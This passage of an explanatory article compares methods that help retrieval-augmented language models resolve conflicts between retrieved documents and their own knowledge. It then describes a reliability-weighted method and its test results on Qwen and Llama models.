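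| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithfulRAG | Three model calls before the final one, and a search through the passage | No | No |
| ARR | A second model run for every token | Yes | No |
| IGD | Up to four more model runs for every token, and short preview answers | Yes | No |
| SCOPE | None | No | Yes |

FaithfulRAG also works with commercial models that return only text, but it offers the least protection against false documents. SCOPE adds no delay after training, but it requires a model the developer can train. Sun and colleagues tested it only on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

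### Telling the system how reliable its documents are

Pham and Tran argue that a system can't settle conflicts well without knowing how often its documents are right. For a conflict in which one source is right, their formula amounts to

odds that the text is right = usual odds for such conflicts × strength of the evidence

The same evidence should lead to different answers in a carefully edited archive and on the open web. Suppose the evidence in one case favours memory by 3 to 1. If text from the archive is right in nine conflicts for every one where memory is right, the combined odds still favour the text by 3 to 1. If text from the web and memory are right equally often, the odds favour memory by 3 to 1. A rule that ignores the collection will therefore choose wrongly in one of them.

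Their method therefore lets the user state what share of documents is reliable. The model writes short notes from its own knowledge in six separate runs, and a small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many runs produced it. The model gives one answer from the text and another from its knowledge. Software adjusts the answers' probabilities for the stated reliability and returns no answer if no candidate is more likely right than wrong.

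Writing the notes before answering helped a great deal. When the documents were false but the model could answer the question without them, Qwen3.5 35B gave the right answer 67.0% of the time with the notes and 8.2% with an ordinary prompt that allowed it to use its own knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 32.2% and 12.0%.

When set to the true share of reliable documents, the method beat the best alternative by up to 26 points on the same score and never did significantly worse, whatever the mix of true and false documents. But the researchers built those mixes themselves, so they knew the share exactly. Someone running a search system would have to estimate it, perhaps by checking a sample of retrieved pages by hand. Even with the exact share, the method's gains disappeared where the model didn't know the answer itself.
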